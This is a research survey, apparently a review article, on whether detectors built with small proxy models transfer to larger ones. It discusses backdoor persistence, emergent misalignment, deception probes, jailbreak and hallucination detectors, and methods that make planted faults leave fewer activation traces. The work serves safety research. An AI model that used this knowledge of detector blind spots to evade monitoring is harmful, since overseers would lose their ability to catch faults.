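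The reported share counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so it overstates how often a detector that reads one reply per prompt would see the backdoor behaviour. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success per attempt, the share would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, and the smallest model's 13.1% would correspond to a $p$ of about 0.4%. Prompts differ, so the average chance could be higher, up to 13.1%. Even with the exact trigger, a behavioural detector would therefore see an ordinary reply from this model at least 86.9% of the time.

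*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite trend for some simple backdoors. After fine-tuning on clean data, up to 91% of one backdoor's effect persisted in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Even before fine-tuning, these simple methods had planted the backdoor less reliably in the larger model. Backdoors with optimised triggers persisted better.

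Some backdoors last longer than others even in models of the same size. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and spread the poisoned examples through training in different ways. The trigger worked almost every time in each version, but later training on clean data weakened the backdoor at different speeds. It seems that size alone can't predict whether a backdoor will last, so a builder who puts proxies through realistic later training has to test the trigger again afterwards.

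### Broad misalignment from narrow training

A backdoor does what its planter intended, but fine-tuning can also cause faults that nobody trained for directly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and it is a useful test for proxies because the broad fault arises as a side effect, more like a natural fault. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced strong emergent misalignment in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips.

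With insecure code, small models are much less reliable proxies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, met this test with both random seeds. Three others met it with one seed.

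The size of the effect correlated with the number of parameters (0.67, with GPT-4o included), but models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned by this measure, and the correlation rose to 0.90. Several of the test sentences concern harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data, so that result is less surprising. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 models scored worse.

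Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation to size among eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If a model shows behaviour $b$ at rate $r_b$ before fine-tuning and $r'_b$ afterwards, its score is

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r'_b-r_b}{1-r_b},$$

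which is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, gives 0.5. The table shows the average over all eight behaviours and three of the individual scores. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

| Model | All eight | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
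| Qwen3, 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Ministral 3, 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |

The two papers are compatible, since the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest is above the size of the largest model here. Within this range, model family matters more than size. The two Gemma 3 models have nearly the same average and deception scores, though only the larger one became sycophantic. The two Qwen3 models also resemble each other. The newer Qwen3.8 hardly changed at all, perhaps because its unusual architecture let the LoRA adapters change the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each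 combination with a single seed, so small differences in the table may be noise.

Models can have the same misalignment rate and still differ in these ways. Domingues and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models the eight questions used in most studies of emergent misalignment. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A builder who matched proxies to a target by their overall rate could choose proxies that misbehave differently from it.

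The length of training also matters. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment from training on insecure code, they could avoid it by stopping earlier, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. Unlike the backdoors in MNTD's undertrained shadow models, emergent misalignment tends to appear late in training, so a proxy trained for less time to save money may never develop it, even if it has as many parameters as the target.

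### How a detector could learn the trace of planting

Even if the behaviour is the same at every size, the act of planting it may leave signs that a natural fault lacks. The experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* show how strong these signs can be. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and computed the average difference between their activations in the middle layer,

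$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big),$$

for each of the first five token positions $j$. They then translated these differences into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with food.

A language model acting as an investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions. Without the activation differences, it succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

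The likely cause is that all the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so the model can predict them better by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

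A small calculation shows what this could do to a detector. Suppose a fault shifts a model's features by a vector $f$, and the narrow training used to plant it shifts them by another vector $t$ at right angles to $f$. Every faulty proxy has both shifts, and every clean proxy has neither. If the features otherwise vary equally in all directions, the best linear detector has weights $w=f+t$, and the gap between the average scores of faulty and clean proxies is

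$$w\cdot(f+t)=\lVert f\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2 .$$

A target with a natural fault has only the shift $f$, which raises its score by $w\cdot f=\lVert f\rVert^2$. If $t$ is three times as long as $f$, this increase is a tenth of the gap between the two groups, and a detector with its threshold halfway between them would miss the fault. The detector would also flag a harmless model with the same narrow training, because that model's score would rise by nine tenths of the gap.

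Testing such a detector on larger models might not expose the problem, because the traces appeared in both small and large models. A detector that had learned them might transfer well from small models with planted behaviour to large ones and still miss natural faults.

One safeguard is to give the clean proxies equally narrow training. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 datasets by fine-tuning a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no misalignment. Both groups of proxies would then have much the same trace of narrow training, so the detector would gain less from using it.

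### Making planted faults more realistic

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* proposes mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data to reduce the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers, the investigator could no longer reliably name the subject of the fine-tuning. However, mixing in unrelated text also weakens the planted fault. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the lowest dose of unrelated text made the traces disappear, but the model also adopted the false facts less firmly. Using fewer fine-tuning documents had the same drawback.

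In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default. They planted demographic biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers medical questions, such as a tendency to recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients. Mixing in an equal amount of chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, because the model picked up the style of the added data. Mixing also brought no benefit, because the unmixed models already had almost no traces in their activations. These results conflict less than they seem to with the earlier experiments on mixing, which used synthetic documents about false facts, because Wang and colleagues also found traces in other models trained on such documents.

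They recommend two other methods. The first is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of imitating a single answer. On a scale where 1 means as good as the original model, it preserved between 0.10 and 0.17 more of the model's medical accuracy than imitation did. The second is to move the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

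$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}} .$$

In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong as before at $q=0.8$ but too weak to count at 0.6 or below. As $q$ decreased, the model's medical accuracy recovered from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original. A builder who lowers $q$ would have to use the same value for the clean proxies, because for LoRA adapters $q=0.8$ makes every weight change 20% smaller, and a weight-based detector could easily learn that difference instead of the fault.

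The method used to plant a behaviour affects how easily it can be detected, even when the behaviour is equally strong. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several methods to plant three harmless quirks, including the false baking facts, in 1-billion-parameter models. A tool that describes activations in words revealed some versions much better than others, although the models showed the quirk equally often. More realistic models can be easier or harder to inspect. Wang and colleagues examined 163 of their biased models and found that a racial bias was more visible in the activations of models that kept more of the original's medical accuracy, while a gender bias was less visible in those that kept more of its chat quality.

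None of this work compares a planted fault with the same fault in a model that acquired it naturally. The remedies make planted models look more like the originals by a few measures, but they may leave other signs of planting that a detector could use.

### Small models that answer first

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) uses the similarity between small and large models to judge prompts rather than models. Its safeguard is meant to stop jailbreak prompts, which get a model to give harmful answers that it would normally refuse to give. A small draft model first answers the prompt, usually 20 times, and a safety classifier checks each answer together with the prompt. If the classifier marks more than 15% of the answers as unsafe, the system refuses the prompt without sending it to the large model.

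The idea depends on whether prompts that are dangerous for the large model also draw harmful answers from the small one. Cai and colleagues tested this with three large models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters, and six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion. They measured how often a prompt made for a large model got a harmful answer from both that model and a small one. With one draft answer per prompt, the rate reached 0.88 for one class of prompts. For another class, it peaked at 0.53 and was below 0.2 for most pairs of models.

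Size was not the main reason for these differences. SmolLM-135M often gave harmful answers to the same prompts as the large models, while its successor SmolLM2-135M, which is the same size, did so far less often. Agreement also varied by subject. It was often above 0.6 for hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, and generally lower for fraud, illegal drugs and cyberbullying. Even within violence, prompts made for two of the large models transferred to the most responsive small models at rates of 0.70 to 0.90, while those made for the third often transferred at rates below 0.20.

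The safeguard can work despite weak agreement because a small model almost never gives unsafe answers to ordinary prompts, so it can refuse a prompt when at least four of 20 drafts are unsafe. Adding a 125-million-parameter draft model to a classifier that otherwise read only the prompt reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32% on average. The average reduction was 57% for the class of prompts that transferred well and 8% for the other.

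The system also missed 17% fewer attacks on average than the classifier did when it read the large model's answer, but the results varied so widely that the drafts probably did worse for some combinations of model and attack. Detecting an attack from a draft took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full answer could take more than five minutes. Both systems accepted about 98% of harmless prompts. Those prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the false positive rate could be higher for legitimate questions about drugs or computer security.

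A draft model can only reveal a danger that it shares with the large model. If someone has planted a backdoor in the large model, the draft model won't have learned the trigger and will probably answer as if the trigger were ordinary text. The safeguard could still catch an openly harmful request, but not a harmless-looking prompt that activates the backdoor.

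## Hallucination detectors moved between language models of different size

A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. Ordinary language models hallucinate on their own, so the builder of a hallucination detector doesn't have to plant the fault, as the builder of a backdoor detector does. The detector also judges one answer at a time rather than a whole model. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, make labelling easy by counting an answer as hallucinated if the model commits to it and its meaning doesn't match a reference answer. They count "I don't know" as truthful.

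Small language models can cheaply supply thousands of labelled answers with naturally occurring errors. But many hallucination detectors use the activations of the model that wrote the answer as features, so they are difficult to transfer to a larger model, which has different activations.

### Why copying a probe fails

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector, so it doesn't fit a model whose vector has a different length. Equal lengths don't solve the problem, because training arranges each model's activations differently. Suppose two models each have two activations, and model A encodes truthfulness in the first while model B encodes it in the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) works on model A but measures something unrelated in model B.

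Deng and colleagues trained three kinds of hallucination detector on the activations of each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The models' activation vectors have the same length, so each detector could be applied to the other two models without any conversion. All three kinds worked well on the model they were trained on but were close to chance on the others.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

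A builder can convert a probe by learning how the two models' activations correspond. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations of a source model and a target model on the same text. The builder runs both models on ordinary text without labels and fits a matrix $M$ and a vector $c$ so that $h_A \approx M h_B + c$. If the source model's probe has weights $w$ and constant $b$, then

$$w\cdot h_A+b\;\approx\;(M^{\top}w)\cdot h_B+(w\cdot c+b).$$

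The new weights $M^{\top}w$ have one entry for each of the target's activations, whatever the target's width. The builder also has to choose which layers to match. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) recommends matching layers at a similar relative depth, such as the middle of each model.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well such converted probes work. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with one probe that detects whether an answer is true and another that detects whether a review is positive. The converted probes retained 81 to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. For example, if the target probe had an AUC of 0.90, a converted probe retaining 85% would have an AUC of $0.5+0.85\times0.40=0.84$.

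This is good evidence that different families encode truthfulness in related ways, but it doesn't test a large change in size. The true and false answers came from a ready-made dataset, so the probes were not detecting the models' own hallucinations. Sadeghi and Becker also chose the regularisation strength that worked best on the target, which requires labelled target data, so a user without such data might get slightly worse results.

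Other researchers have mapped activations from smaller models to larger ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes moving probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. It also describes moving steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The vectors were meant to change the language of the response, and they transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that transfer usually weakened steering more than probing.

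### CHORD: an answer as a graph of relations

CHORD doesn't require a separate map for each target model. Its features describe how the activations within one answer relate to each other. It processes an answer as follows:

1. Take the activation vectors at a fixed number of layers and answer tokens.
2. Bring every vector to the same length by spreading its entries out evenly and filling the gaps with zeros. Stretched to six entries, (3, 5, 7) becomes (3, 0, 5, 0, 7, 0). Then cut the vector into a fixed number of blocks.
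3. Treat each block, at its layer and token, as a node in a graph. Five layers, seven tokens and four blocks, for example, would give 140 nodes for any model.
4. Describe each pair of nodes by how far apart they are in layer, token and block position, and by how similar their contents are.
5. Pass information between the nodes with an attention network, combine them into one vector, and compute the probability that the answer is truthful.

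Training uses several source models. Each step holds out one of them and favours updates that also improve the detector's performance on that model. This makes the detector less likely to rely on peculiarities of a single model.

Relations might transfer better than raw activations because distances don't depend on how a model arranges its coordinates. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, $h_B=Qh_A$, every entry could be different, but the distance between any two tokens would be the same:

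$$\lVert Qh-Qh'\rVert=\lVert h-h'\rVert .$$

Real models are not rotated copies of each other, and a rotation can mix the blocks of coordinates that CHORD compares. CHORD's nodes also contain the activations themselves, so the argument explains only part of the design.

Before training the full detector, Deng and colleagues checked whether simple, fixed relations would transfer. For two nodes at layers $\ell$ and $\ell'$, tokens $t$ and $t'$, and blocks $b$ and $b'$, they used

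$$R=e^{-|\ell-\ell'|/\tau_1}\,e^{-|t-t'|/\tau_2}\,\lVert h_{\ell,t,b}-h_{\ell',t',b'}\rVert ,$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how quickly the relation weakens with distance in the network and in the text. They trained a small neural network on one model's features and tested it on another's, for five pairs of models. With raw activations, the AUC was 0.47 to 0.52. With these relations, it was 0.69 to 0.73.

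The relations also made the models more alike. For each answer, Deng and colleagues found the ten most similar answers among 5,000, separately in each model. Two models shared only 3 to 11% of these neighbours with raw activations, but 15 to 30% with the relations. However, the relations were only used as weights for averaging the activation vectors, so the features still depended on each model's coordinates. It is not clear why this averaging helped so much.

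Deng and colleagues trained the full detector on two model families and tested it on a third, across eight models and seven benchmarks of factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and tool use. Its average AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.715 for the best method that needs no training. Four older trained detectors averaged 0.498 to 0.518, even though those that needed fixed-length vectors received the same stretched vectors. The older detectors averaged 0.637 to 0.680 when tested on the same model but an unfamiliar benchmark, so changing the model seems to lower their AUC more than changing the task.

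CHORD needs both its attention network and its training procedure. Its average fell to 0.708 without the attention network and to 0.727, about the same as the best untrained method, with ordinary training.

### CHORD's test across sizes

For the test across sizes, Deng and colleagues divided the same eight models into three groups:

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Small | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 3 8B |
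| Medium | Qwen3 14B, Ministral 3 14B |
| Large | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 35B |

They trained each detector on all the models in one group and tested it on every model in another. The comparison included six methods that need no training:

- Perplexity measures how unlikely the answer's words were.
- Semantic Entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers.
- EigenScore also measures variation across samples, but in the activations.
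- Lexical Similarity compares the wording of the samples.
- Verbalize asks the model how confident it is.
- InterrogateLLM tests whether a model can reconstruct the question from the answer.

Three of the four older trained detectors, MM, SEP and SAPLMA, classify activations. The fourth, LapEigvals, uses patterns of attention between tokens. The table gives the average AUC for CHORD, the two best untrained methods and SAPLMA, which was usually the best of the older trained detectors.

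| Trained on → tested on | CHORD | InterrogateLLM | Semantic Entropy | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small → medium | 0.776 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.605 |
| Small → large | 0.766 | 0.727 | 0.717 | 0.587 |
| Medium → small | 0.769 | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.606 |
| Medium → large | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.717 | 0.595 |
| Large → small | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.618 |
| Large → medium | 0.780 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.609 |

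CHORD had the highest average in all six directions, so its ranking of answers transfers between these groups. But its lead was smallest from small models to large ones, the direction that matters most to someone using small proxy models. In that direction, it beat InterrogateLLM by only 0.039 on average and by 0.011 on the programming benchmark. An AUC of 0.766 means that the detector would rate a random hallucinated answer as more truthful than a random correct one about 23% of the time. AUC measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether a threshold chosen on small models would work on large ones.

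Deng and colleagues caution that the groups differ in more than size. The small group covers all three model families, but the medium group has no Llama model and the large group has no Ministral model. The groups also contain different numbers of models, so the results can't isolate the effect of parameter count. Neither direction of transfer was consistently better. Moving detectors from large to small models worked better than the reverse, but moving them from small to medium models worked slightly better than the reverse.

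Another comparison suggests that detectors work less well on large models when they train only on small ones. CHORD averaged 0.766 on the two large models when it trained on four small models, which included relatives of both. It averaged 0.819 in the test across families, which excluded relatives of the target but used five source models, one of which was always large. Including one large model in the training set may help more than including a small relative of the target, though nobody has tested this directly.

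A detector can also avoid the problem of width by using token identities instead of activations, as GURI does in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026). The paper applied GURI without retraining to answers from other models, in 18 combinations of source model, target model and dataset. GURI was a better measure of truthfulness than the target model's own confidence in 17 of them, but it beat an existing detector trained on the target's own answers in only five, so labelled answers from the target were still valuable.

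### TRACE: reusing the labelled answers

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, transferred only the training data. TRACE detects harmful responses, such as instructions for a cyberattack, not hallucinations. It learns 800 recurring activation patterns and assigns each token to the nearest one. A recurrent network then processes the activations and patterns in order and judges the complete response. It also estimates the risk while the model is still writing. If $q_i$ is the estimated chance that the response becomes harmful at token $i$, given that it was safe until then, the risk after $t$ tokens is

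$$R_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i),$$

which can only stay the same or rise.

To build a detector for a new target model, Garg and colleagues ran another model's responses, already labeled for safety, through the target and recorded its activations. They used those activations to learn new patterns and train a new detector, then tested it on the target's own responses. The table gives F1 scores for all combinations of three 8-billion-parameter models, and for Kelp, an earlier detector that also uses activations.

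| Target | Who wrote the training responses | TRACE, full response | TRACE, while writing | Kelp, full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 | 0.933 | 0.935 | 0.900 |
| | Llama | 0.910 | 0.886 | 0.824 |
| | InternLM | 0.933 | 0.928 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.916 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.779 |
| | InternLM | 0.944 | 0.907 | 0.605 |
| InternLM3 8B | InternLM | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.906 |
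| | Qwen3 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.909 |
| | Llama | 0.887 | 0.871 | 0.893 |

TRACE's F1 fell by at most 0.054 when it used another model's responses, and in one case it rose by 0.011. Kelp's F1 fell by as much as 0.311, so reusing responses works better for some detectors than for others.

This approach avoids collecting and labelling 9,000 responses from each new target. It still requires running the target on the existing texts, with access to its activations, then learning the patterns and training the detector. Only the method and the labels transfer, which is the weakest of the three levels of transfer. The approach could still be practical for a large target, because processing 9,000 existing texts takes far less computing power than training the target.

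Garg and colleagues' three models are all the same size, but a result on hallucinations suggests that labelled text from a smaller model can also be used to train a detector for a larger one. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained a probe on the activations of Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The probe worked about as well when trained on labelled text from Llama 3.1 8B as on text from Mistral Small itself, with AUCs that differed by at most 0.02.

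The same paper also left each probe on its original model and had that model process other models' answers, so the builder needs only the target's text. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, and all probes did worse on answers from larger models. The paper's explanation is that a small model may lack the knowledge to check a correct answer from a large one. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) similarly found that the size of the detector's model seemed to matter more than whether that model had written the answer. A small proxy is therefore at a disadvantage when judging a large model's answers, even if its probe is well trained.

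### Deception probes at four sizes

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* is the best-controlled test of model size. It trained a separate probe for each of four Gemma 3 models, which have nearly the same design, and used the same datasets for all four. In one dataset, the model answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. In another, it played characters who deceive. A third contained answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. The last column below gives the AUC for a probe trained on the role-play data and tested on the third dataset.

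| Parameters | Best layer for factual questions | AUC on factual questions | AUC from role-play to contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 of 26 | 0.999 | 0.797 |
| 4 billion | 33 of 34 | 0.998 | 0.854 |
| 12 billion | 23 of 48 | 0.999 | 0.433 |
| 27 billion | 27 of 62 | 1.000 | 0.222 |

The method clearly works at every size when the training and test data are alike. But the near-perfect scores may come from detecting the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite that instruction, and at the two sizes checked, the probe separated these answers from honest ones just as well.

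Narrow training data also made probes on larger models seem more fragile. The probe on the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance when the answers imitated pirates, Shakespeare or other styles. After training on four styles, the probes had an average AUC of 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion on four other styles. A builder who compares probes across sizes using narrow data could mistake this weakness for an effect of scale.

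Transfer between kinds of deception is harder to predict from small models. The role-play probe also detects contradicted beliefs in the 4-billion-parameter model, but at 27 billion parameters the same procedure produces a probe that usually ranks them in the wrong order. Probes trained on factual questions and tested on contradicted beliefs showed no smooth trend with model size, with AUCs of 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 from the smallest model to the largest. Matching the layers more carefully at the two largest sizes did not improve transfer on average.

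## Choosing training data with small runs

Developers of large language models routinely compare candidate training sets by training a small model on each, because training the full-size model on every candidate would cost too much. This work doesn't involve detectors, but it provides controlled tests of when conclusions from small models hold for larger ones, because researchers can afford to train a moderately large model on the same candidates and check whether the comparison comes out the same.

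One common method, RegMix, chooses the proportions of sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), the developer trains a small model on each of many random mixtures and fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions. The developer then uses the regression to score many simulated mixtures and trains the large model on the one predicted to perform best. *RegMix-D* (2026), a later version that changes the mixture during training, uses 128 or 512 one-million-parameter proxies to choose data for a one-billion-parameter target. This version worked better when the developer updated the mixture using the target's own loss than when the proxies determined the whole schedule. The paper attributes this to differences in how proxies and target train.

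These methods assume that data mixtures rank similarly on small and large models. This ranking transfer is all the developer needs, because picking the best mixture doesn't require a threshold. Success at choosing data is therefore weak evidence that a detector's threshold would transfer.

### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ items without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$,

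$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With four items, the formula reduces to $1-\sum d_i^2/10$. Suppose small models rank four datasets A, B, C, D, and consider three invented outcomes on the large model:

| Dataset | Rank on small models | Large model, outcome 1 | Large model, outcome 2 | Large model, outcome 3 |
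|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A developer who picks A gets the best dataset in outcome 1 and the second best in outcome 2, although the correlation is 0.8 in both. In outcome 3, A is the worst choice. Like the AUC, rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be perfect even if the small models' estimates of how good each dataset is are far off.

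### How the learning rate changes the ranking

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared rankings of 23 training sets. The sets included different mixtures of the same sources, well-known web collections, and versions with stricter or looser filtering. The proxies were three models with 70 to 125 million parameters, and the targets were GPT2-Large (774 million) and Pythia-1B.

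Researchers normally train every proxy with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. Wang and colleagues object that the developer will later tune the large model's settings to whichever dataset wins. In their view, the best dataset is therefore the one with the lowest validation loss after tuning,

$$D^{*}=\arg\min_{D}\ \min_{s}\ \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D;s)\big),$$

where $\theta(D;s)$ is the model trained on dataset $D$ with settings $s$. To find this minimum for the target models, they searched a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

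The ranking of datasets was most sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. One test compared 125-million-parameter models trained on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM did better on both validation loss and benchmark questions at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher rate.

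A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how this can happen. If the dataset's training loss has gradient $g$, and the validation loss has gradient $g_v$ and curvature $H$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the validation loss by about

$$\eta\, g_v\!\cdot g-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg .$$

The dot product measures how well the dataset pushes the model in a useful direction, and the squared term measures the harm from overshooting. For example, suppose an invented dataset A has $g_v\cdot g=1.0$ and $g^{\top}Hg=800$, and another, B, has 0.8 and 200. At $\eta=0.0001$, A lowers the loss by 0.000096 and B by 0.000079, so A ranks higher. At $\eta=0.001$, A lowers it by 0.0006 and B by 0.0007, so B ranks higher.

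Wang and colleagues propose training proxies with a learning rate between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, instead of the usual $3\times10^{-4}$ or $10^{-3}$. At the usual rates, each proxy's ranking of the datasets correlated below 0.75 with the ranking for the tuned GPT2-Large. At rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxies. A developer who used the usual rates and tried only the top few datasets on the target model could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available.

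At low learning rates, the other settings made little difference. The correlation stayed above 0.90 for batch sizes from 32 to 256 and for weight decay from 0.001 to 1.0. In a smaller test with 14 datasets and a 410-million-parameter target, it stayed above 0.85 when the proxies trained on up to eight times the usual amount of text.

Proxies trained this way learn so slowly that they are poor language models, but they rank datasets better than well-trained proxies do. Their training can also stop early, since the correlation was above 0.95 after 3,000 of 11,000 steps. It was clearly lower after 1,000 steps, when the learning rate was still rising to its full value, but a shorter warm-up fixed this.

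The proxies with high learning rates contained useful information that their final loss obscured. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked by the sum of $g_v\cdot g$ over the first 2,000 steps, the ranking had a correlation of about 0.88 with the target's, even at learning rates where the correlation for the ranking by loss had fallen below 0.4. So a proxy can fail because of what the experimenter measures, even if its size and training are adequate. The targets tested were only about 6 to 14 times larger than the proxies.

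### How often the data repeats

Wang and colleagues used each text only once. Developers often have too little high-quality text to do this, so they repeat it during training, which can also make small runs misleading. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using proxies with as many parameters as the target model but trained on fewer tokens.

A training run of $T$ tokens that draws a share $h$ of them from a high-quality dataset of $n$ tokens goes through that dataset $Th/n$ times. For example, an 8-billion-token run that draws 10% of its tokens from a 100-million-token dataset goes through the dataset eight times. A proxy run one-sixteenth as long, with the same proportions, gets through only half of it. The developer can restore the eight passes by also cutting the dataset to one-sixteenth of its size.

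Without repetition, high-quality text seems to have no drawback, so relying on short runs leads to choosing far too much of it. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a mix of Wikipedia articles and web text, a short run's estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points without a correction for repetition and by 10 points with it.

Matching the repeats didn't always help. With a 30-million-parameter model, it increased the error from 25 to 55 points. When Zhou and colleagues extrapolated from runs of several training lengths, the uncorrected runs were often at least as accurate as the corrected ones, but those runs used much more of the target's token budget.

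### Measuring reasoning in small models

Some abilities barely show up in a small model's test scores. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, cite earlier findings that models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters score no better than chance on some reasoning tests. They also tracked accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, as models trained on more text. Larger models improved steadily, but the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fluctuated and drifted slightly downward, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that more training was harmful.

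Accuracy is a poor measure for small models because it counts only correct final answers. A model can get better at every step of a solution and still answer every problem wrong. The probability that the model assigns to a correct answer changes more smoothly, but many benchmark answers are in a format that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so this measure can be noisy too.

Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, uses a written solution instead:

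1. Have a leading large model solve each problem and save its reasoning.
2. Run the small model over this text and record the probability $p_i$ it assigns to each token.
3. Compute $-w_i\log p_i$ for each token, where the weight $w_i$ is the large model's own confidence in the token, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A low total means the small model predicts good reasoning well. The weights are meant to reduce the influence of formatting, such as line breaks and numbering.

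Koh and colleagues ranked 25 datasets by model performance on science and common-sense questions, using proxies with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters and a target with 1.2 billion. rBridge put 80.8% of dataset pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Five other measures needed at least 100 times more computation to rank the datasets as accurately. With the smallest proxies, ranking by ordinary accuracy was about as reliable as guessing. Koh and colleagues left out harder tests such as MATH500 because results at this scale are too noisy.

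In a different kind of test, Koh and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model on the same data and compared them at 15 points, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They then fitted a curve that predicts the large model's accuracy from a measurement on the small one. For this test, the table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy that the curve explains.

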